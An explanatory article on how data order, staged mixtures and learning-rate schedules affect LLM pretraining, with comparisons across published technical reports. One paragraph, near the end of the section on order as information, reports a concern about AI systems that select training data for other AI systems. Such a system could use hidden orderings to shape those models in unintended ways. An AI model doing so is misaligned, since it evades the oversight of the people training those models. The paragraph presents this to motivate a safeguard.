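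Ai2's late stages also used to be smaller. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced a special data mixture during annealing, which it called a late-stage curriculum. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-weight version on 4 trillion tokens, then made three separate runs of 50 billion tokens each and averaged the resulting models.

The table compares these plans. "Late share" is the proportion of tokens after the first planned change to a selected mixture or to longer sequences. Arrows separate successive stages or values. "Not stated" means that Google's account of Gemma 4's pretraining omits the detail, but a dash doesn't imply that a source omits it.

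| Model | Tokens by stage | Changes in data | Context length | Learning rate | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 4T → 50B (three runs, averaged) | Special mixture added | 4K | — | 1.2% per run |
| *Olmo 3*, 7 billion weights | 5.93T → 100B → 50B | Web 76% → 27%, code 7% → 20%; then 34% long PDFs | 8K → 8K → 65K | 3×10⁻⁴ → 3×10⁻⁵ in first stage | 2.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 15T → 5T → 33B | Web crawl 49% → 38%, more selected PDFs; then 46% long-context data | 8K → 8K → mostly 1M | 2.5×10⁻⁴ → 2.5×10⁻⁶ in second stage, then constant | 25% |
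| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | over 30T → about 5T → hundreds of billions | More science, code, reasoning and synthetic text; then long documents | 4K → 4K → 32K | Faster decay in second stage | about 15% |
| *Kimi K2.5* | 15T → 500B → 200B | High-quality text, long videos and reasoning added | 4K → 32K → 262K | — | 4.5% |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash model | 32T in total | — | 4K → 16K → 64K → 1M | Decays to 2.7×10⁻⁵ near the end | — |
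| *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* | 20T → 300B → long-context stages | — | 4K → 8K → 32K → 256K | 3×10⁻⁴ → 3×10⁻⁵ → 8×10⁻⁶ | at least 1.5% |
| *A.X K1 Technical Report* | 7T → 1.66T → 600B | Complex web text; then long reasoning and whole code projects | 4K → 4K → 16K → 32K | Warm-up, plateau, decay | 24% |
| Gemma 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The late stages' share of training tokens ranges from about 1% to 25%, and the two Olmo models are near the bottom. Among other fully open models, the share is 17% for Marin 32B, 18% for K2-V2 and 20% for Apertus 70B, according to Ai2's token counts. Olmo 3 is a good guide to how a staged run works, but its late stages make up a smaller share than usual.

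### Where mid-training begins

Developers define mid-training differently. Ai2 uses the term for the 100-billion-token stage before long-context training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) uses it for a stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens that covers the postponed decay of the learning rate, the extension of context from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and a shift towards long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work. The notes on Kimi K2.5 use it for the long-context stages. NVIDIA calls its 5-trillion-token stage phase 2 of pretraining, so a search for "mid-training" could miss a quarter of the run.

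Changes in the data need not coincide with changes in the learning rate. SK Telecom notes that the two don't directly correspond in A.X K1. In its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), seven months later, the learning-rate decay starts together with the second data stage. Tencent's learning rate had already fallen to a tenth of its peak after 13.5 trillion tokens and stayed there for the rest of the 20-trillion-token stage, so annealing started from a low value. K2-Horizon instead raises the learning rate back to its peak at the start of mid-training before lowering it again. Two models can therefore both train on selected mathematics late in the run, but with much larger updates in one than in the other.

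A new stage can use different data sources without changing the proportions of web, code, mathematics and other categories. *No Second Run* (2026) documents a model trained on about 11.8 trillion tokens, and two of the model's stages differ only in this way. The last stage has a different mixture, with 15% of its data coming from agents' work.

### How far these runs represent the frontier

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists web documents, code, images and audio as pretraining data and gives a cutoff date of January 2025. Its pretraining section doesn't give a token count, data mixture, learning-rate schedule or training stages. Google describes the pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives token totals, including 14 trillion for the largest model. Those totals don't establish how many tokens Gemma 4 was trained on or in what order.

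None of the models in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, so applying these figures to their models is an inference. The documented models are not far behind in ability. In June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1458 in its thinking mode on Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers, and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508. A gap of that size means people would prefer Claude's answer about 57% of the time. Similar scores don't require similar training, but several developers with competitive models have independently settled on staged runs, so it would be surprising if the leading laboratories had gone back to a single shuffled mixture. The size of their late stages is much harder to guess, because it varies widely among the documented models.

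### How much of a run is in random order

Within a stage the order is close to random, and the developer chooses the order of the stages. One way to measure the balance is to pick two tokens at random from the whole run and ask how likely they are to come from the same stage. If they do, shuffling largely determines which comes first. If they don't, the developer's plan does. For stages with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability is

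P(same stage) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

This comes to about 95% for the smaller Olmo 3 model, 74% for Qwen3, 62% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 61% for A.X K1. By this measure, "shuffled" is a fair description of Olmo 3 but a rather loose one of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose plan fixes the order of more than a third of all pairs.

The average doesn't show the large differences between kinds of text. In Olmo 3, an ordinary web page could come up almost anywhere in the run, but the curated reasoning and instruction data can appear only in the last 2.5%.

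## How a batch's position affects the final weights

A batch's effect on the final weights depends on when it appears in training, mostly because the learning rate changes during the run and later updates partly erase earlier ones. How much it matters that Olmo 3's reasoning and instruction data comes last depends on the size of these effects.

### Two updates in either order

Suppose a model with weights θ trains on batch A and then on batch B, with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two batches at θ. Training on A moves the weights by −ηg_A, so B's gradient is no longer exactly g_B when its turn comes. It is about g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is B's Hessian, a matrix that describes how B's gradient changes as the weights move. The two possible orders give

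θ_AB ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

θ_BA ≈ θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

and the difference between them is

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Swapping two identical batches would not change the final weights. Two large random batches from the same mixture are fairly similar, so swapping them usually changes the weights little. Swapping a batch of code with a batch of fiction can change them more.

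A model with a single weight shows the effect. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and batch B has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1. The weight starts at θ = 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Training on A moves the weight to 0.5, where B's gradient is 1.5, so training on B then moves it to −0.25. The opposite order ends at +0.25. With a learning rate of 0.05, the results are −0.0025 and +0.0025. Making the learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes the gap between the two orders a hundred times smaller, as the η² in the formula implies. In each case, the weight ends up closer to the minimum of the batch that came last.

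In this example, every update moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards the current batch's minimum, m:

new θ = (1 − η)θ + ηm

Each later update therefore multiplies an earlier batch's contribution by 1 − η. At a learning rate of 0.5, ten more updates leave 0.1% of that contribution, and at 0.05 they leave 60%. A high learning rate gives a batch more influence at first but also makes that influence fade sooner.

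Later batches reinforce what they have in common with earlier ones. If every batch's loss were lowest at a weight of 1, the weight would move to 1 and stay there. Likewise, a language model won't forget common grammar just because its first examples came early. A batch's position should matter more for things that few batches contain, such as an obscure fact or an unusual style.

### Learning-rate schedules

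If training alternates between A and B for a long time, the weight never settles. At a learning rate of 0.5, it ends up jumping between −0.33 and +0.33. At 0.05, it moves between about −0.026 and +0.026, much closer to 0, where the average loss of the two batches is lowest. But a low learning rate takes many more updates to approach the minimum from far away, so developers usually start with a high rate and finish with a low one.

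Most schedules begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. A constant schedule then keeps the rate there. A linear schedule lowers it by the same amount at every update, and a cosine schedule follows half a cosine wave, so the rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the end. Meta used a cosine schedule for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the learning rate rose to 8×10⁻⁵ over 8,000 updates, then fell to a hundredth of that over 1.2 million updates.

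A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for a long plateau, then lowers it in a short decay at the end. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes a model trained this way, with a decay phase of 80 billion tokens, 8% of the run. Its developers compared several decay shapes and chose one that falls steeply at first, halving the rate in the first quarter of the phase. With a plateau, developers can also decide late in the run when to stop, which is how NVIDIA could return to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint of Nemotron 3 Ultra and start the decay from there.

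### Final weights as an average of past updates

Most developers of large language models use an optimiser called AdamW, which modifies plain gradient descent in two ways. It rescales the gradient of each weight by that gradient's usual size, and it shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero at every update (weight decay). If u_t is the rescaled gradient at update t, averaged over the last few batches, and λ is the strength of the weight decay, then

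θ_t = (1 − η_tλ)θ_{t−1} − η_t u_t

This has the same form as the one-weight example, with ηλ in place of η. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, pointed out that AdamW's weights are therefore a moving average of its past updates, each scaled by −1/λ. When the learning rate varies, update i has the following coefficient in the final weights:

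c_i = η_iλ × ∏(1 − η_jλ), with the product running over all later updates j

The factor η_iλ is the update's initial share, and the product is the fraction of that share that remains. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay in language-model training. With that decay and a learning rate of 0.001, each update shrinks the existing weights by 0.01%, so contributions fade over roughly 1/(ηλ) = 10,000 updates.

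With a linear decay to zero, the coefficient is largest some way before the end. Let η₀ be the peak learning rate, T the number of updates, and r the fraction of the run that remains, and ignore the warm-up. The learning rate is then η₀r, and the coefficient is approximately

c(r) ≈ η₀λr × exp(−½η₀λTr²)

The factor r favours early updates, which had a higher learning rate, while the exponential favours late ones, which later training has had less time to erase. Setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum at

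r = 1/√(η₀λT)

For a run of 600,000 updates with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, η₀λT is 60, so the coefficient is largest when 13% of the run is left. The table compares this schedule with others for the same run. The last three columns show how much of the average comes from the final part of training.

| Schedule after warm-up | Run left at the largest coefficient | Share from last 30% | Share from last 10% | Share from last 1% |
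|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 45% |
| Cosine to zero | 24% | 72% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| Linear to zero | 13% | 93% | 26% | 0.3% |
| Plateau, then linear to zero over the last 10% | 4% | over 99.9% | 95% | 3% |

Late data has a large coefficient only if the learning rate is still fairly high when the model trains on it. If a developer saves the best text for the last 1% of training, that text gets almost no weight in the average under a cosine schedule, but nearly half under a constant one. Lower learning rates spread the average more evenly. With a weight decay of 0.1, Llama 3's peak learning rate and 1.2 million updates make η₀λT about 10, rather than 60.

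These coefficients cover only an update's direct contribution. An early batch also affects every later gradient indirectly, by changing the weights at which those gradients are computed. In the image experiments described earlier, early training largely determined which region of low loss a network ended up in, even though later updates would dominate an average like this one.

Updates that make up a small share of the average can also change behaviour a lot. Meta fine-tuned its largest Llama 3 models on example conversations for about 9,000 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. If the weight decay was 0.1, those updates make up less than 1% of the average, yet this kind of training does much to turn a base model into an assistant. The small contributions add up because fine-tuning batches all train the model towards the same format and manner.

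### Testing the final model on its own past batches

To measure how well a model retains each part of its training, researchers can go back through the batches in order and compute the finished model's loss on each one. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, call the result a training re-evaluation curve:

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

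The curve shows the loss of the final weights θ_T on B_t, the batch at update t, as a function of t. The batches come from a shuffled corpus and are about equally difficult on average, so the curve would be flat if the model had retained them all equally. In practice it has a dip, usually in the later part of the run. On early batches, the final model does about as well as on text it has never trained on.

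The shape of the dip resembles the AdamW coefficients turned upside down, but the curve stays higher in early training than the coefficients alone would predict. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to drift. An early update pointed in a direction that lowered the loss on its batch given the weights at the time. The weights then moved a long way, and from their new position the same direction may no longer help, or may even raise the loss. The team therefore predicts the curve's shape with

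1 − c^p × t^m

where c is the coefficient, t is now the fraction of the run completed, and p is fixed at 0.5. The exponent m controls how heavily the formula discounts early updates. If m is 5, for instance, t^m is 0.03 halfway through the run and 0.59 after 90% of it. The team fitted a rule for m on models with 111 million weights, using the number of training tokens per weight and the timescale on which AdamW averages its updates. For models with up to 3.3 billion weights, the predicted and measured curves had a correlation of about 0.98. A developer can thus estimate the curve before training starts.

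### Placing selected data in the dip

The curve describes shuffled data, so it doesn't by itself show where selected data would help most. To find out, Bergsma and colleagues trained 30 models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens each. Of these tokens, 45 billion came from a general mixture without GitHub code, and 5 billion came from a mixture that was 30% GitHub code. They tried placing the 5 billion tokens in each tenth of the run, under three learning-rate schedules, and measured each model's loss on held-out text from the code mixture.

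Under all three schedules, the code helped most in the tenth of the run where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The most informative schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run. The code helped most just before this cut, and the re-evaluation curve rose after it. The loss on new batches fell rapidly after the cut, which might have led a developer to introduce the code then. Putting the code last, as is usual for selected data, would also have been worse than putting it just before the cut.

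With linear decay to zero, the curve turned up at the very end, but its average was still lowest over the last tenth of the run, and that was the best tenth for the code. The coefficient formula alone would have given a different answer, because with this run's settings it peaks when about 30% of the run remains. The drift term moves the predicted dip later. The upturn matters more for smaller datasets. If the developer has only enough selected text for 1% of the run, the best position is probably a little before the end.

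For each schedule, the team also trained a model with the code mixture spread evenly over the whole run, and only the best of the ten positions did better. A developer who concentrates selected data in the wrong tenth can therefore do worse than one who spreads it evenly. The best position for code was also the worst one for general text, because the code displaced general text from the part of the run that the model retained best. The model seems to learn more from whatever data is in the dip, so moving one dataset there reduces what it learns from the rest.

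The team trained one model per position, so small differences between neighbouring tenths could be noise. But the best tenth matched the curve under all three schedules, which would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if position made no difference.

Bergsma and colleagues ran a larger test on a model with 3.9 billion weights that had already trained on 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero. They raised the rate again and trained on another 18 billion tokens, including 1.3 billion from a mixture with much more mathematics. They put this mixture either around the middle of the extra training, where the curve was low, or at the very end. Putting it in the middle gave a lower loss on held-out mathematical text at all three learning rates they tried. The effect was small, as expected when the inserted data makes up 0.14% of all the training tokens.

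At the highest of the three learning rates, even the well-placed mathematics left the model worse than before the extra training, although this rate produced the deepest dip in the curve. The curve is therefore useful for choosing a position once the schedule is fixed, but not for choosing between schedules. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that the high learning rate made the model memorise particular texts without learning much that carries over to new ones, but leave this for future work.

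The dip is also shallower when a model trains on more tokens per weight, so careful placement may matter less for small models with very long runs. The dip is deeper in models that send each token to only a few of many sub-networks ("experts"), where each expert trains on a fraction of the data. Many recent large models have this design. However, the largest model in these experiments had 3.9 billion weights, and the team didn't compare facts with reasoning, or instructions with stories.

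Findings about early data also conflict somewhat. Bergsma and colleagues cite a 2024 attribution study that traced the influence of individual training examples. It found that influence was high during warm-up, low for a long stretch afterward, and then gradually rose. Their own curve shows almost no retention of early batches. Both results could be right, because a batch can affect later training even if the final model no longer retains its contents.

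### Llama 3's final updates

Meta annealed the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 on the training problems of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The smaller model's scores on held-out problems improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, but the larger model's improvement was negligible. Meta concluded that the larger model already reasoned well enough without such specific training examples.

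Bergsma and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that the model had almost no chance to learn from the problems. The annealing phase of the 405-billion-weight model lasted 40 million tokens, or about three updates at 16 million tokens per batch, and the learning rate had already fallen to a hundredth of its peak before they started. With a weight decay of 0.1, three such updates would contribute about one ten-millionth of the average that makes up the final weights.

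This explanation assumes that Meta ran its benchmark test within the 40-million-token phase. But the test was a separate run, since the released models trained without the benchmark problems, and Meta doesn't give its length. Forty million tokens is also an oddly short phase, especially as Meta averaged several checkpoints from within it. The figure may be a misprint, since Meta used 40 billion tokens when it annealed a half-trained 8-billion-weight model to judge the quality of new datasets. Even 40 billion tokens would contribute only about 0.01% of the average at such a low learning rate.

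Meta's explanation is plausible too. After post-training, the larger model scored 96.8% on GSM8k, compared with 84.5% for the smaller one, so it had little room to improve. But it had more room on MATH, a harder test, where it scored 73.8%. Repeating the experiment on the larger model with a longer annealing phase and a higher learning rate would help distinguish between the two explanations. Other developers have annealed for much longer. Tencent's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a phase of 300 billion tokens with about 9 million per batch, or some 33,000 updates.

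A low learning rate can also raise scores without any specially selected data. Bergsma and colleagues point to an NVIDIA study of a model with 15 billion weights that had finished its main run at a tenth of the peak rate. NVIDIA trained it on 300 billion more tokens of the same mixture, less than 4% of the original amount, while lowering the rate to zero. Average accuracy rose from 48.9% to 51.5%. If NVIDIA had also changed the data, it would have been easy to credit the new data with the whole gain.

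### Order as a source of information

Moving average coefficients describe how much the model keeps from each update, but not whether a sequence of batches can teach it something that no individual example contains. LeDoux argues that a sequence can, if the order is consistent enough for the η² terms in the two-update formula to add up.

LeDoux trained four small two-layer networks on addition modulo 9,973, using the same 300,000 examples and the same initial weights but different data orders. Two of the models learned the task, each with a fixed order. One order was random, and the other was a "stride" order, sorted so that successive values of the first number in each sum were 99 apart. The model trained on reshuffled data only memorised its training examples. The fourth model, trained on examples sorted by their answers, stayed at chance level, about 0.01%. A consistent order was therefore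 not enough for learning, since sorting by answer was just as consistent.

The networks' internal representations provide the best evidence that order carried information. Networks often solve modular addition by representing numbers as waves, which suit arithmetic that wraps round. After three passes in the stride order, the strongest wave in the network's representation of the numbers completed 101 cycles between 0 and 9,972, or one about every 99 numbers. That matches the spacing in the stride order, which can't be inferred from any single example. The same wave appeared with all six random seeds, although each seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of examples. Five of the six networks went on to solve the task, compared with all six trained in a fixed random order.

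Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for fixed orders. Waves of many frequencies can solve it, so almost any repeated order will push the network towards a useful frequency, as LeDoux acknowledges. There is no reason to expect a random order of web pages to help a model learn grammar or history in the same way. The advantage of fixed orders also shrank when examples were plentiful. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all possible sums in the training set, all the models learned the task. Fixed orders needed about 9% fewer passes than reshuffling at a weight decay of 0.1, and up to 32% fewer at a weight decay of 0.01.

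The experiment also doesn't fully separate the order of the examples from their grouping into batches. Reordering the examples changed which ones shared a batch, and a fixed order produced the same batches on every pass, so some of the effect may come from batch composition. A control that kept the batches fixed and shuffled only their sequence would test this. LeDoux also ran the reshuffled and answer-sorted conditions with only one seed each.

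If order can carry information in larger models, reading the training data would not be enough to detect it. LeDoux worries about AI systems that select training data for other AI systems and are rewarded when those systems do well. An AI selecting data this way could come to favour orders that shape the other system in ways nobody intended, even if each text is harmless. Nobody has shown that this happens in a language model, but LeDoux recommends that an independent process randomise the order.

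## Gains from selected data late in pretraining

Developers who finish pretraining on selected data usually report higher benchmark scores. One possible explanation is that the selected data is better and would have helped about as much anywhere in the run. Another is that it resembles the benchmarks, so the model learns to answer test questions in the expected form. The third, and the only one that depends on order, is that the data is more useful late, either because the model has by then learned enough to use it or because the final weights retain it better.

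### Branching from a checkpoint

An annealing experiment starts from a checkpoint partway through a run. The developer trains two copies of the checkpoint, one on the selected data mixture and one on the old mixture, for the same number of tokens and lowers the learning rate on the same schedule. The developer then gives both models the same tests.

The branch with the old mixture is needed because further training at a falling learning rate raises scores by itself. If S is a benchmark score, then

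S(new mixture) − S(checkpoint) = [S(old mixture) − S(checkpoint)] + [S(new mixture) − S(old mixture)]

and only the last bracket measures the change of data. In the NVIDIA study mentioned earlier, more training on an unchanged mixture was worth 2.6 points.

*MiniCPM* (2024) describes an early experiment of this kind on a model with 2.4 billion weights. One branch finished pretraining on ordinary text, and the other on a mixture that included selected text and fine-tuning examples, such as school textbook questions. Both then had the same fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens. The branch with selected data scored 42.3% on the GSM8K math benchmark, against 27.7% for the other branch, and 50.9% against 44.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On the harder MATH problems, it scored only 0.3 points higher.

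MiniCPM's developers used a smaller model to test whether the first branch just needed more fine-tuning. Doubling the fine-tuning from 6 to 12 billion tokens after an ordinary decay hardly changed the scores. Putting selected data in the decay raised the score on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, from about 41% to 49%, although GSM8K fell by more than two points. The decay mixture also contained selected text that was absent from the fine-tuning data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of content.

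In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model, with 7 billion weights, on 800 billion tokens, then continued two copies of it for another 200 billion. One copy kept the old mixture. For the other, they dropped the least filtered web text and raised specialised sources from 7% to 35% of the mixture and code from 22% to 35%. The copy with the new mixture scored 42.6% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for the other, and 23.0% on GSM8K, compared with 14.7%. Both trained on 1 trillion tokens in total, but the copy that switched trained on about 127 billion tokens of specialised text and the other on 72 billion.

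Blakeney and colleagues argue that the new mixture works best as a finishing stage, because MMLU scores were highest when it was used for the last 10% of the run, and the average over many tasks was highest when it was used for the last 20%. But the differences of about half a point near those peaks are within the usual variation between runs. They also didn't test the claim directly by training a model on the new mixture from the start.

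### Trial anneals

Developers also use short branches to choose datasets, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 with trials of 10 billion tokens. In *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) used trials of 50 billion tokens, with about two-thirds from the dataset being tested and the rest from high-quality web pages. A collection of specialised sources such as maths and Wikipedia gave a GSM8K score of 24.1%, compared with 20.9% for high-quality web pages alone. The web pages did slightly better on MMLU, so a trial can rank datasets only for a particular purpose.

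Blakeney and colleagues removed the maths datasets from the data mixture used late in pretraining. The model's GSM8K score fell from 20.5% to 11.4%, below that of the model that never switched mixtures. They concluded that these datasets supply most of the model's mathematical ability. But reading comprehension also fell, from 43.4% to 26.5%, which missing maths knowledge seems unlikely to explain. The late mixture may have made the model worse at following the tests' format, in which case the maths data had been partly preventing this.

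Trial anneals are useful only if their results carry over to the real run. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "stability hypothesis" for the assumption that the mixture that performs best in a small trial should still perform best with a larger model and more tokens. This could fail if a small dataset improves results quickly and then runs out of new material. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) deals with trial length by running six anneals for each source, from 2.1 to 75 billion tokens, and extrapolating from the trend. About 10% of each batch came from the source under test and the rest from the old mixture. A branch trained only on the old mixture served as the baseline.

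### The same data in two orders

To measure the effect of order, researchers have to give two models the same data and change only when it appears. Feng and colleagues did this with 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The first model trained on diverse text, mostly web pages, and then on a mixture with much more maths for the last 40% of the run. The second saw the same total amount of each source, but in random order. The third used each source in proportion to how much text was available.

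| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Code | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to available text, random order | 49.8 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
| Selected proportions, random order | 56.5 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 51.1 |
| Selected proportions, two phases | 56.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

Better proportions account for about 6 of the 7.7 points gained on average, and order accounts for the other 1.7. Order made no useful difference on MMLU but added 9.5 points on GSM8K, nearly as much as the choice of data did. Each condition was run only once, so if runs vary by half a point, the 1.7-point average gain is only slightly larger than chance could produce. The GSM8K gain is too large to be explained by variation of that size.

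Lengthening the second phase from 10% to 40% of the run raised GSM8K from 33.1% to 40.3%, but the score fell again at 50%. A longer second phase also meant more maths and code in total, so this comparison doesn't hold the data fixed. The main result also doesn't directly support the much shorter final stages in models like Olmo 3, since Feng and colleagues' second phase covered 40% of training.

Bergsma and colleagues also held the data fixed when they tested the training re-evaluation curve, and only the best position for the code beat spreading it evenly. Both experiments suggest that order can add something to the benefit of good data, but that a developer would keep much of the gain from a typical late stage by mixing the same material in throughout.

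### Two recent tests on finished models

The largest gains come from experiments that add a new stage to a model whose pretraining had already ended. LLM-jp, a Japanese research project, tried the late mixture from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* on two of its own models, with 1.3 and 7.7 billion weights, that had trained on 19.5 trillion tokens (Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama, 2025). GSM8K scores rose from 1.17% to 30.17% for the smaller model and from 14.86% to 59.06% for the larger one. Those final scores come from averaging the weights of several runs; the best single runs reached 27.90% and 53.53%.

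The larger model needed about 50 billion tokens for this, or 18 hours on 128 GPUs. With a fixed learning rate, training on 300 billion tokens instead lowered the GSM8K score from 51.25% to 17.74%, even though the longer run included four times as many maths tokens. Other benchmarks changed by no more than about 2%. Such a large drop on one test looks more like a change in how the model answers than a general loss of ability, but that is a guess.

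A fixed learning rate also did better than a linear decay to zero in the best configuration for each model, so the benefit of a late mixture doesn't depend on annealing the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest that the selected data may even need a learning rate high enough for the model to learn from it.

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested a similar stage on seven base models with 3 to 24 billion weights from IBM, Meta, Mistral and NVIDIA. They trained each model on about 27 billion tokens of web text, maths, code, science and chat. Average scores on three maths tests rose by 17 to 41 points. The gain was smallest for one of IBM's Granite models, which already scored 26%, and largest for Mistral-7B, which started below 1%. Code scores rose by 6 to 11 points on every model.

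To see which data was responsible, Runwal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Granite model on three mixtures with the same token budget. Maths data raised the maths average from 9% to 36% but the code average only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Adding code raised the code average to 10.7% and the maths average to 45%. Adding science data as well raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 19% to 29%. Most of the benefit came early. In a test on a smaller Granite model, 10.5 billion tokens raised the maths average from 26% to 40%, and tripling the amount added only two more points.

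The new stage also made the models worse at some things. The larger Granite model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by about five points. Its score on finding information in 128,000-token inputs fell from 59% to 6%, because the new training sequences were only 8,192 tokens long. Runwal and colleagues brought this score back up to 42% by averaging in some of the old weights and then training briefly on long documents. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the long-context stage comes last, which avoids the problem.

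In both LLM-jp and PRISM's main comparison, the improved model trained on billions of tokens that the base model never had, and no branch continued with the old mixture. Further training on ordinary text is very unlikely to produce a 40-point gain in maths. But these experiments can't show whether the same data would have helped less earlier in training.

### Familiarity with the test

LLM-jp's GSM8K scores are hard to interpret because the late mixture includes GSM8K's own training problems. More than half of the mixture's maths tokens also come from a dataset of synthetic problems in the same style. Training on these problems is fair because the test problems are different, but a model that goes from 1% to 30% on GSM8K hasn't necessarily improved as much at maths in general.

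Some of PRISM's starting scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge alone. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, yet NVIDIA's Nemotron-H scored 4% before the added stage. It must often have failed to give an answer the grader could recognise. Its later score of 32% therefore includes a large gain from giving recognisable answers.

The form of the answers also changed on maths problems. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that Granite's average response on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, grew from 120 to 2,254 tokens. Its pass rate rose from 17% to 76%. Nemotron-H also wrote much longer answers, but its pass rate fell from 67% to 62%. In the main results of Runwal and colleagues, however, Nemotron-H improved from 49% to 77% on MATH500. The two evaluations presumably used different prompts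 or settings, and whether mid-training appears to have helped this model depends on which evaluation is used.

A model can solve harder problems if it works through them in text, so writing out the steps affects more than presentation. Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to four of the base models without the added stage, which should have taught them any answer format that earned rewards. Three of the four stayed near zero on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and Granite ended about 37 points lower in maths than it did with the added stage. Answer format therefore probably doesn't fully explain the gains, although reinforcement learning can't reward a style of solution that the model never tries.

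A fairer comparison is to fine-tune every model on the test's own format before measuring it. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) did this in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, using models of 70 million to 1 billion weights. They trained each model on 128 billion tokens of web text, with or without a specialised source mixed in from some point onwards, then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks.

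For the largest model, mixing in code lowered the loss on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, while every other source changed it by 0.001 or less. Maths data lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Instruction-style data had almost no effect on any task, which suggests that familiarity with questions and answers isn't the main benefit of late data, though fine-tuning may have already supplied that benefit. The comparison between sources is also uneven, because the model trained on roughly ten times as much code as instruction data. Code made up 20% of the mixture for the last 90% of the run, and instructions made up 5% for the last third.

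Sources helped most when their tokens resembled those of the fine-tuning task more than ordinary web text did. The correlation was 0.87 for the smallest models. Liu and colleagues call this bridging: the specialised data moves the model part of the way towards the task, so fine-tuning has less left to change. They also derive a limit on how much pretraining knowledge K updates of fine-tuning can erase:

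J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ_0) ≤ −η Σ ∇J_P(θ_k)·∇J_T(θ_k) + ηL_P[J_T(θ_0) − J_T*]

Here J_P is the loss on pretraining text, J_T is the loss on the fine-tuning task, J_T* is the lowest possible value of J_T, and η is the learning rate. L_P limits how sharply the gradient of J_P can change. The sum reduces forgetting if the two gradients point in similar directions. The last bracket is how much fine-tuning could still lower J_T, and earlier training on related data makes it smaller. In the GSM8K case, the model with maths data also forgot less web text, as one would expect from the formula. But the formula only gives an upper limit on forgetting, so lowering that limit doesn't guarantee that a model forgets less.

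### When to start, and with how much

If timing matters in its own right, the same data should help more at some points in a run than at others. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tests this by grouping training examples according to when a reference model learned them. It resumes training from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run, each time raising one group's share of the mixture by 10 percentage points for 10,000 updates. At later checkpoints, the most useful group was one that the reference model had learned later. This is good evidence that the value of data depends on the model's current state, at least for how fast the loss falls over a short period. It doesn't establish that maths or instructions should come at the end of training.

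Runwal and colleagues applied the same recipe to different checkpoints of a Granite model with 3 billion weights. The resulting MATH500 scores were 66% from an intermediate checkpoint, 62% from a later one, and 77% from the final one, after the long-context stage. They acknowledge that the final checkpoint had trained on more data and was probably already a stronger model. The drop from 66% to 62% is also evidence against a simple rule that later is better.

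Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for code. They trained models of 70 and 160 million weights and began mixing in code after between 12 and 105 billion tokens, with shares from 10% to 80%. Starting early with 80% code gave the lowest loss on code. When code was introduced at 105 billion tokens, 80% was substantially worse than 10%. They suggest that there is a plasticity window, when the model can still adapt easily to a new kind of data, and that a larger share can't make up for starting after it closes.

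To support that claim, they compare three combinations, in which the loss on code gets worse from each start to the next. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, so it was falling throughout. The last column below, calculated from their settings, gives the number of code tokens, each weighted by the learning rate at the time divided by the peak rate.

| Start of code | Share of code | Code tokens | Learning rate at start, relative to peak | Code tokens weighted by learning rate |
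|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42B tokens | 10% | 8.6B | 85% | 3.0B |
| 63B tokens | 20% | 13.0B | 60% | 2.9B |
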